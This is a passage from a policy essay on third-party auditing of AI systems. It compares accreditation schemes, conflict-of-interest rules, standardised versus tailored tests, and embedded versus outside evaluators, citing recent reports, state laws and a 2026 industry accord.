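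Brundage and colleagues prefer a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. It would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. Companies might still pay their auditors at first, though Brundage and colleagues consider other forms of payment urgent. In Europe, the think tank interface wants the EU's AI Office to accredit evaluators and governments to support them with grants, which would shift some of the cost to taxpayers.

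The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) sets out eight conditions that any such scheme would need to meet. In it, Bogen and two colleagues warn that a badly designed scheme could overlook the most important risks, ignore the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. They give New York City's hiring law as an example of a scope too narrow to change much. Even an accredited and well-paid auditor would have the same problem if the law required the wrong measurement.

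Recent state laws in California, New York and Connecticut give outside assessment a larger role. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, makes large developers describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but doesn't require an independent audit. According to the Federation of American Scientists, safety claims still rest on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies have chosen.

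Six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It calls on developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to check them, while an independent board committee oversees the response. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from the accreditation she recommends, but her objection is still valid. She also warns that smaller developers will go without assurance if it is too expensive.

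Rules on conflicts of interest are hard to write well. AEF-1 is the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that an evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Stricter disclosure and waiting periods could close those gaps. He also points out that an evaluator may soften a report for fear of losing access next time. Having someone other than the company assign the auditor could fix that problem, which disclosure can't.

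### Common standards or tests fitted to the system

Davis and colleagues counted more than 28 approaches and 33 qualities in their 58 documents, and this variety makes the results almost impossible to compare. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, head of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, criticised the usual practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". She said it can bias the results and limits standardisation.

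The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading AI developers, favours assessments fitted to the model, its use, the assessor's qualifications and the risk. There is a good case for this, because a hospital would learn nothing about its triage system from a test of exam monitoring, and one of Kim and colleagues' experts found even their procedure less suitable for general-purpose models. Another expert, however, valued the procedure because it gave everyone the same idea of good practice.

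Much of the disagreement is about who tailors the audit. In the Forum's version, developers may decide when to bring in assessors and how deep the assessment goes, so a developer could leave out a test it expects to fail. Brundage and colleagues would standardise the process and the structure of the report but let the auditor choose the methods and change the scope as problems arise. Every audit of an exam-monitoring system could then report the same basic counts, and the auditor could add tests for disabled students where needed.

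### Embedded or outside evaluators

Evaluators who work inside a company can follow a model through its development, but they may come to depend on the people they are meant to judge. Two of Kim and colleagues' experts wanted assessors to form a lasting partnership with the developer to make sure it acted on their recommendations. Davis and colleagues see a danger in shared responsibility. Nearly two thirds of the documents they reviewed described audits in which several parties shared oversight, and most of those parties weren't independent, so in effect the auditor was auditing itself.

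Access alone doesn't guarantee a good audit, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. An embedded evaluator may see a great deal but be unable to publish it, or may rely on colleagues' explanations without testing them. An outside auditor can publish freely but may never learn that an important record exists.

Embedded evaluators could gather the evidence, and an outside auditor whom the company didn't choose could check a sample of it and sign the conclusion. Combining them this way would cost more than using either alone. To find out whether it's worth the money, researchers could plant the same faults in several test projects and give some to embedded teams, some to outside teams and some to both together. They could then compare what each team found and what it was willing to report.
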